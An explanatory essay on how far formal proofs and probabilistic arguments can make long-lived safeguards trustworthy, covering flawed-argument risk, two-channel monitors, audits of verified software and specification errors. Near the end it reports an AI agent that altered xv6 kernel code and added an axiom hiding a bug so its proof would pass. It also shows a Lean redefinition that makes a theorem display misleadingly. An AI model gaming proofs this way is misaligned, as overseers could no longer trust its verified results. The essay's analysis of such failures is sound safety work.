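DNA screening could use a more modest rule than requiring proof that a sequence is harmless. A synthesizer could refuse any sequence that a competent authority hasn't signed, and engineers could try to prove that it follows this rule. Biologists would still have to decide what to sign, so Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved. That may be an improvement, since a committee can turn down a sequence it doesn't understand.

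"Irreducible" in this argument means irreducible with present knowledge, and how much that matters depends on the safeguard. A proof about the two-key valve needs only a modest model of switches and metal, while one about a screening system that judges sequences itself needs a model of a large part of biology. Research can reduce the error in both cases, and nobody has shown that there is a limit to this reduction.

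### An argument that may itself be wrong

An expert who calculates a risk is really giving the risk on condition that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard rule of probability. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. The argument supplies only P(X | A).

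Suppose a proof, together with a model of the hardware, implies a risk of 10⁻¹² that a given update lets one key open the valve, and that the whole argument has a 10⁻⁴ chance of being flawed. The case where the argument is sound contributes about 10⁻¹² to the total risk. If one flawed argument in a hundred hides a dangerous update, the chance of a flaw contributes 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶, a million times more. Improving the proof's figure to 10⁻¹⁵ would barely change the total.

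The total over 5,000 updates also depends on whether each update has an independent chance of a flawed argument or all of them share a single chance.

| P(X given a flaw) | Risk per update | 5,000 updates, separate flaws | 5,000 updates, one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 39% | 0.01% |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.005% | 0.004% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.000001% | 0.000001% |

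If the updates share a possible flaw, the total risk can't be much higher than the 10⁻⁴ chance that the flaw exists. But reducing the danger per update from certainty to 1% barely lowers the total, because if the flaw exists, at least one of the 5,000 updates will almost certainly go wrong even at 1% each.

The equation can also show how often a flawed argument may hide a dangerous update. To keep total failure below 1% with separate flaws, the valve needs a per-update error of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the chance of a flaw is 10⁻⁴, at most 2% of flawed arguments may hide a dangerous update. Ord and colleagues do a similar calculation for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a 10⁻⁴ chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to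 be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

### How often careful arguments fail

Ord and colleagues use error rates in science and medicine to estimate the chance of a flaw. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that the leading ones get. Because hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, Ord and colleagues think it reasonable to guess that risk analysts make one mistake in 1,000 simple calculations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

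Their closest case is the safety argument for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter" below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each step had a 10⁻⁴ chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far larger than the risk it estimated. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It had counted the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but that evidence is weak because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. They repaired the argument and put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

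None of these rates carries over directly to a machine-checked proof, because they come from arguments that people checked by eye or not at all. Ord and colleagues offer a way to adjust for this. An argument is sound only if its theory is adequate (T), its model is adequate (M) and its calculations are correct (C):

P(A) = P(T) P(M | T) P(C)

A proof checker mainly improves P(C). Leaving aside errors in the theory, suppose the chance of a slip in the reasoning is 10⁻³ and the chance of an inadequate model is 10⁻⁴. The argument has about a 1.1 × 10⁻³ chance of being flawed. If machine checking cuts the chance of a slip to 10⁻⁹, the total falls to about 10⁻⁴, an elevenfold improvement. A checker a thousand times better would still leave the total at about 10⁻⁴, because it would not reduce the chance that the model is inadequate.

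Model errors can be large even when experts know the stakes. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Their model had left out the contribution of lithium-7, and checking the arithmetic would not have caught the omission. Fallout from the test killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

### Wrong proofs with true conclusions

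The chance of disaster given a flaw is the hardest number to estimate, but mathematics offers some reason to think it is well below 1. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay by Gwern that relies on anecdotes, finds that wrong proofs of true statements are far more common than wrong proofs of false ones. Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most new results were true although perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition and could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems. The collider argument fits the same pattern, since its conclusion still held after the repair.

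Mathematicians do sometimes believe false statements. Gwern cites the seventeenth-century scholar Marin Mersenne, who believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. In 1903 Frank Cole disproved this by giving the number's two factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, which anyone can check by multiplying them.

Whether the comforting pattern extends to safeguards depends on where an update comes from. Mathematicians mostly try to prove statements they already have good reason to believe. Engineers who write an update, test it and then prove it correct are in much the same position, and if the proof turns out to be broken, the code probably works anyway. But when a program searches for any update the checker will accept, there is no such independent reason to trust the result. If the update passes by exploiting a soundness bug, the chance of disaster could be close to 1.

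### Never zero, or never below some number

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw in an argument can mean that the true risk is lower than estimated, but an estimate of 10⁻¹² leaves almost no room below it and a great deal above. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an extreme case, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. For such a figure to hold despite a 10⁻⁴ chance of a flaw, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 10⁻³⁶.

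They acknowledge that their argument also applies to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value. If a report estimates a risk of 10⁻⁹ and their method gives 10⁻⁶, the combined estimate is still about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

This shows that the remainder is never exactly zero. An argument can't fully allow for its own failure, because that takes another argument, which may fail too. (Gödel's theorem sets a separate limit on what formal systems can prove about themselves.) This reasoning doesn't establish a fixed lower limit on the remainder. The equation gives an upper limit instead. If the risk is 10⁻¹² when the argument is sound, and the chance of a flaw is 10⁻⁴, the total risk is at most about 10⁻⁴. Getting a lower limit from the equation would require showing that both the chance of a flaw and the danger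 given a flaw must stay above some positive number.

Independent arguments reduce the error that stays outside the proof. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for using them. The study gives three arguments, each covering the case in which the earlier ones fail: any tiny black holes would evaporate; stable ones would probably keep an electric charge; and stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

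The reduction stops at whatever the arguments have in common. Suppose each of several arguments for the valve has an independent 1% chance of failing, and all rely on one premise that has a chance s = 10⁻⁶ of being false. With k arguments, the chance that they all fail is

s + (1 − s) × 0.01ᵏ

Two arguments bring the probability of error to about 10⁻⁴, and three bring it to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Further arguments barely lower it, because it can't fall below s. In this sense there is a floor, but it comes from the premise and not from proof in general. The floor need not be high, since a flaw that all the updates share counts only once.

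For the valve, the shared premise might be that requiring two keys is the right rule. A second proof, a third checker and a mechanical lock built to the same rule would all depend on that premise. Ord and colleagues recommend having a "red team" of devil's advocates challenge the experts who make the assessment. At the plant, the red team would look for situations where the two-key rule does harm, such as a fire that traps one of the key holders while the pressure rises.

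## The view that a proof lowers a probability which must still be estimated

If a proof always leaves some chance of error, engineers still have to estimate how large that chance is. Bev Littlewood of City, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California, treat the proof as evidence for that estimate. In their view, a proof makes a fault less likely, and an assessor has to put a number on the remaining probability. That number then goes into the same safety calculation as the failure rates of pumps and switches.

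### What testing can measure

A faulty program fails when circumstances trigger the fault, not from wear, so its failure rate depends on how often those circumstances arise. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) puts the lowest rate that testers can feasibly measure at about 10⁻⁴, and even that requires them to choose test cases with the same probabilities as in real use.

Aircraft need much lower rates. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe in 100 ways, and none should happen in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

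In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to confirm by testing that a system's failure probability is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, testers running one copy of the system would wait 1.14 million years on average for a single failure, or about 114,000 years with ten copies. Fixing faults along the way and extrapolating the improvement doesn't make testing practical either. In one of their examples, 23 faults had to be removed, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

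The valve is an easier case because people rarely use it. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, it would need only about 16 days of testing to reach the same standard. But the valve's testers would have to know what attempts to open it will look like centuries from now, and repeat the tests after every update.

### The probability that software is perfect

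Littlewood suggested claiming instead that critical software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long people use it. Perfection is stronger than correctness, because code is correct if it meets its specification but perfect only if the specification was also right. The code that never opens the valve, for example, is correct but not perfect.

Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, so the assessor estimates the probability that it is imperfect. This probability can be understood as a degree of belief, or as the share of programs that would contain a fault among all those that similar teams might have written for the same job by the same methods.

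Rushby connects this number to failure with the standard rule that Ord and colleagues applied to flawed arguments:

P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) P(imperfect)

Perfect software never fails, so the first term is zero. If we assume the worst, that imperfect software always fails, then

P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect)

This bound doesn't grow with use. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, illustrate this with demands, the occasions on which a safeguard has to act. To be 99% sure of no failure in 100 demands, an assessor needs a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ per demand. The same confidence over 10,000 demands requires about 10⁻⁶. Someone who is 99% sure that the software is perfect can be at least as sure that it won't fail in any number of demands.

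That would suit a safeguard meant to last for millennia, but the bound holds only while the software stays the same. Each update produces a new program that needs a new judgement, so the doubts can compound over many updates, as per-update errors do.

### Rushby's hazards

What could make formally verified software imperfect? Rushby goes through the possibilities, proposes remedies and ranks the dangers that remain.

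| Hazard | Remedy | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers misunderstand what the system needs to do | Take the requirements directly from the safety case, the overall argument that the system is safe | Left out of the calculation |
| The formal statements contradict one another | Use definitions that cannot conflict, or show that some structure satisfies all the axioms | Eliminated |
| The formal statements are consistent but wrong | Try to prove what should follow from them, and run them where possible | Largest |
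| The proof leaves gaps, for example between a verified design and the running code | Verify as much as is practicable, then test the whole system | Second |
| The proof tool accepts a false proof | Use a small or verified kernel, or several different checkers | A distant third |

Contradictory statements are dangerous because anything can be proved from them, including the theorem the engineers want. Wrong statements are harder to rule out. Researchers who mechanically analysed a number of specifications written in a language called Z found flaws in most of them. For the valve, engineers could test their specification by trying to prove that the two keys together open it. The attempt would fail if the specification allowed code that never opens it.

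Rushby bases the ranking on his own experience. Others have found flaws in his specifications, but none invalidated a theorem. He ranks faults in the proof tool last because, as of 2009, he knew of no false result that had escaped into wider use, although every major tool had had such faults. That record is weaker evidence about a gate that faces automated search for these faults.

His most questionable choice is to leave out misunderstood requirements, which he considers the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. He argues that such an error would undermine the safety case for the whole system, not just its software. That is a reasonable division of work, but his own definition of perfection includes having the right requirements. Whoever decides whether to rely on the valve must still account for the chance that the requirements are wrong.

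If software is allowed a 10⁻⁴ probability of imperfection, Rushby would assign about 10⁻⁵ of that to the proof tool and divide the rest between wrong formal statements and gaps in the verification. On these figures, a flawless proof tool would lower the probability of imperfection by only about a tenth.

The chance of at least one faulty update in 5,000 updates of the valve depends on how much of Rushby's 10⁻⁴ doubt is new each time. If all of it is new, the chance is 39%. If the specification and the proof tool never change, and only the doubt about gaps, say 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, arises afresh with each update, the chance is about 20%. If careful comparison with the old version removes nine-tenths of the doubt about gaps, the chance falls to about 2%.

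### A simple monitor beside a complex controller

Engineers have long hoped to reach very low failure rates by combining separately written programs, but experiments show that such programs do not fail independently. Some demands are harder than others, so a demand that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail too. If failures were independent, three versions that each fail once in 1,000 demands would all fail together once in 10⁹ demands.

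Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply two small probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. The idea came from Littlewood's work in the early 1990s on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor by itself. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was correct. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so someone might plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

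Suppose the valve is arranged similarly. A complex controller, A, checks pressure, temperature and schedules before it lets the valve open. A simple monitor, B, checks only for the two keys and can hold the valve shut whatever A does. Let pA be the probability that A wrongly permits a given attempt to open the valve with one key, and pB the probability that B is imperfect.

1. If A works on this attempt, the valve stays shut.
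2. If B is perfect, the valve stays shut.
3. The valve can therefore open wrongly only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be safe, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design. For known values of pA and pB, it tells us nothing about whether A will fail on this particular attempt, so we can multiply the two probabilities.

The result is

P(system fails on a given demand) ≤ pA × pB

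Step 4 would not work with two ordinary failure rates, because a failure of A would suggest that the demand was hard, and B is also more likely to fail on hard demands.

With pA = 10⁻⁴ and pB = 10⁻³, the bound is 10⁻⁷. Testers could measure the first number, and the second asks for much less than certainty about the monitor. But A and B may have something in common, such as a stuck key switch or a mistaken rule. If C is the probability of such a common-cause failure, the bound becomes

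C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

Littlewood and Rushby think an assessor could plausibly put C as low as 10⁻⁷ for truly shared faults. They use 10⁻⁵, which matches the limit British nuclear guidance recommends for such claims. The valve's total is then about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, and C accounts for 99% of it. Improving the monitor from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ would reduce the total by only about 1%.

These figures are for one demand. If someone tries the valve with a single key every 50 years, there will be 200 attempts in 10,000 years. In this model a shared fault defeats both channels on the first attempt, so C counts once, while A can fail on any attempt. The chance that A fails at least once is about 2%, so the total is about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

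The total can't rise far beyond pB, however badly A behaves, because a perfect monitor would stop every dangerous attempt. With pB = 10⁻³ and C = 10⁻⁵, the total stays at about 0.1% even after thousands of bad updates to the controller, well below the 1% that the valve's owners wanted. This suggests that they should make changes in the controller and leave the monitor alone for as long as they can. But the estimate depends on the monitor, its rule and its surroundings all staying right for 10,000 years, and 10⁻⁵ seems much too low for everything that could go wrong with those.

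### When the monitor is the problem

Two Airbus incidents show how a monitor can fail. In February 2005, two engines of an A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty. The aircraft had two fuel computers and had put the "healthiest" in charge, but that computer could not send its commands. A separate device watched for low fuel, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to a mistaken idea of what made a computer healthy, and call the incident essentially a common-cause failure. They suggest that a monitor watching the distribution of fuel between tanks would have raised the alarm much earlier.

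The other danger is that a monitor acts when it shouldn't. On an American Airlines A300 in May 1997, software treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast. The software reset a data connection, and the instrument displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover.

At the valve, the equivalent would be a monitor that holds it shut while the pressure rises. The monitor can cause this failure alone, so multiplying by pA does not reduce its probability. Where an unnecessary intervention would have very serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby say the monitor may need a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁶ for this kind of fault. Roughly 10⁻³ could be enough if tests showed that the monitor would rarely intervene wrongly even if it had a fault.

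### Beliefs that depend on each other

The two-channel bound takes pA and pB as known, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. If the controller fails a test, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so trust the monitor less too.

Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo found a bound that holds however the two beliefs are related. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% sure that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that pB is below 10⁻⁴, they can be 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. They must still allow a 15% chance that it is higher, with no limit on how high it could be.

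A long run without failures doesn't show that the monitor is perfect, because software that fails extremely rarely would produce the same record. In the worst case consistent with an assessor's limited beliefs, even an infinite number of successful tests doesn't raise confidence in perfection. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, recall this result from their earlier work and avoid the problem by requiring only "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that the system will probably never fail in its lifetime. Tests can support this claim more easily, but the permitted rate depends on how long the system has to last, so the bound becomes partly dependent on time.

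### Learning from earlier versions

Zhao and colleagues (2018) calculate how much a developer's record of working systems should increase trust in its development process. In a simplified example, an assessor begins with a 5% doubt that the process produces perfect software at least 90% of the time, and any imperfect product fails once in 1,000 demands. Ten earlier products that each passed 10,000 tests reduce the doubt to about 2%, and it would still be about 2% if each had passed a million. Fifty products that each passed 10,000 tests reduce it to 0.05%.

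An often-updated safeguard could supply many such products, which might make later updates easier to trust than early ones. But each version would need a substantial record, and the process would have to stay much the same through generations of engineers and tools. Favorable evidence can even increase doubt. In a more general version of the model, with very limited starting beliefs, ten successful products raised the doubt from 5% to 5.7%, because the evidence was a slightly better fit for a process that makes reliable but imperfect software.

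Littlewood and colleagues, in their work on replacing software with a version that people think is better, deal directly with updates. Suppose the old version fails with a known probability pA on each demand, and the assessor has confidence c that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the expected failure probability of the new version is

1 − c(1 − pA)

With c = 0.99 and pA = 10⁻³, that is about 1.1%, eleven times the old figure. Even if the old version were perfect, the result would be 1 − c. To reach the 2 × 10⁻⁶ required for the valve, its engineers would have to be 99.9998% sure that an update made nothing worse. A machine-checked proof that the new code always gives the same answers as the old is strong evidence for this claim.

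Successful tests can also lower the estimated failure probability, but only up to a point. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old version's failure probability is at most 10⁻³, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the new version's worst-case failure probability is 11%. After 1,000 successful tests it is about 0.1%, and further tests can't reduce it below that. If the assessor also gives the old version a 50% chance of being perfect, 10,000 successful tests reduce it to about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

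Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old version's record as a starting point for assessing an improved version can be too optimistic, even when the new version is certain to be no worse. An improvement may turn a bad program, which tests would expose, into a mediocre one that passes them.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for this kind of worst-case reasoning. The assessor only has to say how likely the failure rate is to fall within each of a few ranges, and a formula gives the lowest chance of surviving future demands that fits those beliefs and the test record. If the valve's assessor is 99% sure that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴, the worst-case chance of surviving 200 demands is 97.0% before testing and 98.0% after 10,000 successful tests. More tests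 barely improve it, because a rate of exactly 10⁻⁴ remains consistent with the assessor's beliefs. The formula also assumes that successive demands are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence made a significant difference.

### Whether anyone can justify one in a million

A sceptic could object that these formulas only move the difficulty into their inputs. An assessor who gives 10⁻⁶ as a probability of imperfection claims that about one in a million such judgements would be wrong, and nobody has a record of a million judgements to check that claim against. British assessors often refuse to accept any figure below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for a whole system. Rushby leaves open whether 10⁻⁶ is credible.

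Littlewood and Rushby concede much of this. They say that there is no experience of assessing probabilities of imperfection, and their own example assumes a modest 10⁻² for the simple channel. With 10⁻³ for the complex channel and 10⁻⁵ for common causes, the total is still about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The two-channel design can therefore reach a low total from modest beliefs and seldom needs an extreme one.

They also defend smaller figures by pointing to aircraft software. Its developers follow guidelines that aim to remove faults, regulators accept the result where the required failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and experience has so far supported that trust. Littlewood and Povyakalo argue that as failure-free use accumulates, people should increasingly attribute it to perfection rather than to a tiny failure rate. But that experience comes from fleets flying for decades. A single valve will never have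 a comparable record, and even a long record may not distinguish perfection from a very low failure rate.

Zhao and colleagues make a better case for the valve. A claim of perfection can be easier to believe than a claim of a tiny failure rate, because it can rest on a design so simple that its builders had a good chance of getting it right. With only four combinations of keys to check, one in a million may be a fair estimate for the monitor's logic. That estimate is much harder to defend for the switches and the two-key rule, which the monitor shares with the controller. Littlewood and Rushby accept that a figure below 10⁻⁵ may be hard to justify for common causes, and that this would limit what anyone can claim for the whole system.

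## Wrong specifications and unproved code

Rushby ranks wrong formal statements as the top hazard and gaps in the proof as the second, based on his own experience. Other people have since attacked verified programs to see what breaks, and the bugs they found are better evidence of where the problems are. People still disagree about whether more work makes these errors rarer or whether they persist because each update adds new ones.

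### What breaks when people attack verified programs

CompCert, the verified C compiler, faced the first large test. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, report that this method found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. Lepiller (2019), in *Formal verification of open source software*, quotes the team as saying that after about six years of processor time, they could not make CompCert's development version produce wrong code. The few bugs they found were in unverified parts of CompCert.

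In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code of three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. Most came from false assumptions at the boundary between verified and unverified code. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) points out that none of the bugs was a fault in the original protocols. Fonseca's team then built a testing tool for that boundary that could detect 13 of the 16 automatically.

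*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 audit of lean-zip, a Lean version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The auditor removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to another AI agent, Claude, which might have given up early if it knew the code was verified.

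Claude tested the library by fuzzing, running it on huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs to see whether it failed. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory fault in the verified code, such as writing past the end of a buffer or using memory already released. Four inputs caused crashes, and the investigation revealed two bugs.

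One was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number a 64-bit machine can hold in one word, the sum wraps round:

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 ≡ 23 (mod 2⁶⁴)

The program therefore gets 23 bytes of memory and reads much more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file that is marked as holding an enormous amount of data can trigger this. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had the bug.

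The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, about which nobody had proved anything. The parser reads the size given in a ZIP file and requests that much memory without comparing it with the file's real size. A tiny file with a stated size in the exabytes therefore makes the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program makes the comparison.

More proof could have prevented the parser bug, but no further theorem about lean-zip would have removed the runtime bug, which a valve controller written in Lean would share. The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but it is not due to the proofs alone. Claude's tools mostly detect crashes and memory faults, and Lean's design prevents many of these even in unverified programs.

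### Why some code stays unproved

In all three audits, the bugs were mainly in code or assumptions outside the proofs. Such code is common. Huang and colleagues surveyed 32 verified systems in real use and found that 22 of the teams had relied on unverified elements. One of these systems was CoCon, which manages paper reviews for academic conferences and has proofs that it keeps information confidential. The second conference to use it exposed a bug that could leak private information. The bug was in the web interface, which the proofs didn't cover.

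Engineers sometimes leave code unproved for speed. The developers of HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, compile it with GCC because programs compiled with the verified compiler CompCert run 10–20% slower. In other cases, the tools can't handle the code. When Klaus and colleagues couldn't translate a production function from Rust into Lean, they rewrote its mathematical core in a simpler form and verified that. They state that the two versions are equivalent, but the machine-checked theorem covers only the rewritten one.

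With enough work, engineers can leave much less to be trusted without proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. Their theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It also covers the start-up code and the assembly language, which seL4's developers still list among their assumptions. AI agents wrote the proofs, and the project took 102 days. It uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program, even though xv6 has only 6,657 lines of code and generations of students have read it.

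This is good evidence that effort can reduce the amount of unproved code. The remaining trusted base of xv6 is mostly the proof checker, a model of the hardware and the statement of the theorem. The theorem statement is a specification, and verifying lower layers of the machine does not correct errors in it.

### How a true theorem can mislead

A specification can fail because a property is missing. The best-known example is WPA2, a security standard for Wi-Fi. A phone and a router that use it exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on a fresh key. In 2005, researchers published a proof that the key stays secret and that nobody can forge the messages. Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the protocol with what they called a key reinstallation attack:

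1. The phone receives the third message, installs the key and starts numbering its packets from the beginning. It encrypts each packet using the key and the packet's number, so it must never use a number twice with the same key.
2. The attacker blocks the phone's reply.
3. The router assumes that its message went missing and sends it again.
4. The phone installs the same key a second time and restarts the numbering.
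5. The attacker can now compare packets that share a number and recover some of their contents.

The key stayed secret and nobody forged a message, so the theorem was still true. But the researchers hadn't required that a device install each key only once, and a proof checker wouldn't have caught that omission.

Huang and colleagues give a smaller example from a library for the programming language Eiffel. The specification for removing an item from a table required that the item be gone afterwards and that the count drop by one. A program could meet it while scrambling everything else in the table. The developers of the verified version fixed this by requiring the new table to equal the old one without that item. This closes every such gap in the specification of the table's contents, but it wouldn't have exposed a missing rule about time, memory or how often something happens.

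A specification can also fail because a definition means something other than what readers expect. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example:

```lean
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes "+" mean multiplication for whole numbers, so the theorem is actually 1 × 0 = 0, which is true, and the kernel correctly accepts it. But Lean's usual commands for inspecting a theorem still display it as 1 + 0 = 0, and as of May 2025 none of the officially supported checks detected the redefinition.

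The same line would keep the valve from ever opening. The code counts keys and opens the valve when `a.toNat + b.toNat` reaches two, but if "+" means multiplication, two keys give 1 × 1 = 1. The theorem that the valve opens only with both keys would still pass, and the code and the theorem would look the same on the screen.

The remaining danger is inconsistent axioms. Suppose the valve's engineers copy two claims from different manuals: every key switch reports within 5 milliseconds, and the key switch on the long cable takes at least 8. If they enter both as axioms, they create the kind of contradiction Rushby warned about. The checker would then accept even a proof that the mistyped code, which opens the valve with either key, meets the two-key rule.

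A false axiom can do damage even if it contradicts nothing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to verify the xv6 function that allocates file records. The agent didn't notice a bug in the function, and to complete the proof it altered the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid the bug. Their build now lists every axiom that the main theorem depends on, which would expose an addition like this one, but someone still has to judge whether each axiom is true.

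A false premise inside a theorem is harder to spot because it doesn't appear on such a list. The xv6 project had a theorem about surviving crashes that seemed finished, but it assumed that the disk held a fresh copy of the original files after every restart. It therefore proved nothing about files a user had saved before the crash. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, which the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether all the projects were complete.

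### Keeping proofs current

These mistakes matter more for a safeguard that people keep changing. seL4 has the longest public record of proofs maintained alongside changing code. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that it has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof that the C meets its specification. Estimates of the original effort depend on what people count. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) puts it at about 12 person-years, while Huang and colleagues give 20.5 for the proof of correctness alone.

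Updating the proofs for a later feature, called reply capabilities, took about a person-year. Huang and colleagues estimate that a large new feature would take 1.5 to 2 person-years, less than a tenth of the original effort. According to *OpenBSD formal driver verification with SeL4* (2023), the seL4 team was still keeping its proofs up to date with the public code 14 years after the work began.

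The amount of work a change requires affects which changes people make. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, quotes a 2013 review in which Kevin Elphinstone and Gernot Heiser wrote that verification "creates a powerful disincentive to changing the kernel". For a safeguard, this disincentive is partly an advantage, since fewer updates mean fewer chances of error, but it becomes dangerous when a new threat makes an update urgent.

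Other projects have found changes much cheaper, though they measured different things.

| Project | What the engineers proved | First verification | A later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The C code meets a full specification | 12 to 20.5 person-years | 1 to 2 person-years for a large feature |
| iFACTS, a British air-traffic control system | Mainly that the program has no run-time errors | 3 hours of computing for a full run | Seconds of computing for a small change |
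| xv6 | The compiled kernel and several programs behave as specified | 102 days, with AI agents | Several hours of an AI agent's work |

iFACTS is a long-running example of a proof gate. Its developers must prove every code change correct before they add it to the program, and air-traffic controllers have used the system since November 2011. For most of the code, though, the proofs rule out faults such as dividing by zero. They don't establish that its predictions of where aircraft will be are right.

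A long-lived safeguard's specification may also grow as engineers update it, which makes the proof longer. A study of seL4 and other large proofs, cited in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves. If each of the valve's 5,000 updates lengthened its specification by 0.02% of the original, the specification would double and the proof would become four times as long. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* concludes that engineers should build systems from small modules with simple specifications, so that they can verify each one separately.

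AI may make the length of proofs less important. Every change to xv6's source code shifts addresses throughout the compiled kernel and breaks proofs that refer to them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human engineers would want to repair those proofs after every compilation, but agents did it each time within hours. Changing an existing specification was the slowest part of the project because many other files depended on it. The agents were also worse at revising existing specifications than at writing new ones, and sometimes returned to the design the researchers had told them to replace.

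Most verified systems have no record of updates to study. When Huang and colleagues surveyed verified systems, they found it difficult to learn whether projects had been updated at all, or whether anyone had verified the new versions. Many of the systems they first considered had been built for research, so their teams abandoned them soon after finishing them. Of the 32 systems they kept, 21 were still active. Five projects, including seL4 and iFACTS, reported that verifying a new version took much less effort than verifying the first. But projects that struggled are less likely to have published anything, so this sample is probably favourable.

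### A bad rule with a good proof

A low cost per update is not evidence that the updates are correct. While the specification stays fixed, the proof gate stops any code that violates it. But if the engineers change the code and the specification together, the new code can satisfy the new specification and still make the valve dangerous.

Take the plant's third key, C. The engineers want any two of the three keys to open the valve, but one of them writes the new rule too hastily:

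```lean
def rule3 (a b c : Bool) : Bool := (a && b) || c

theorem unchanged_without_c :
    ∀ a b : Bool, rule3 a b false = (a && b) := by
  decide
```

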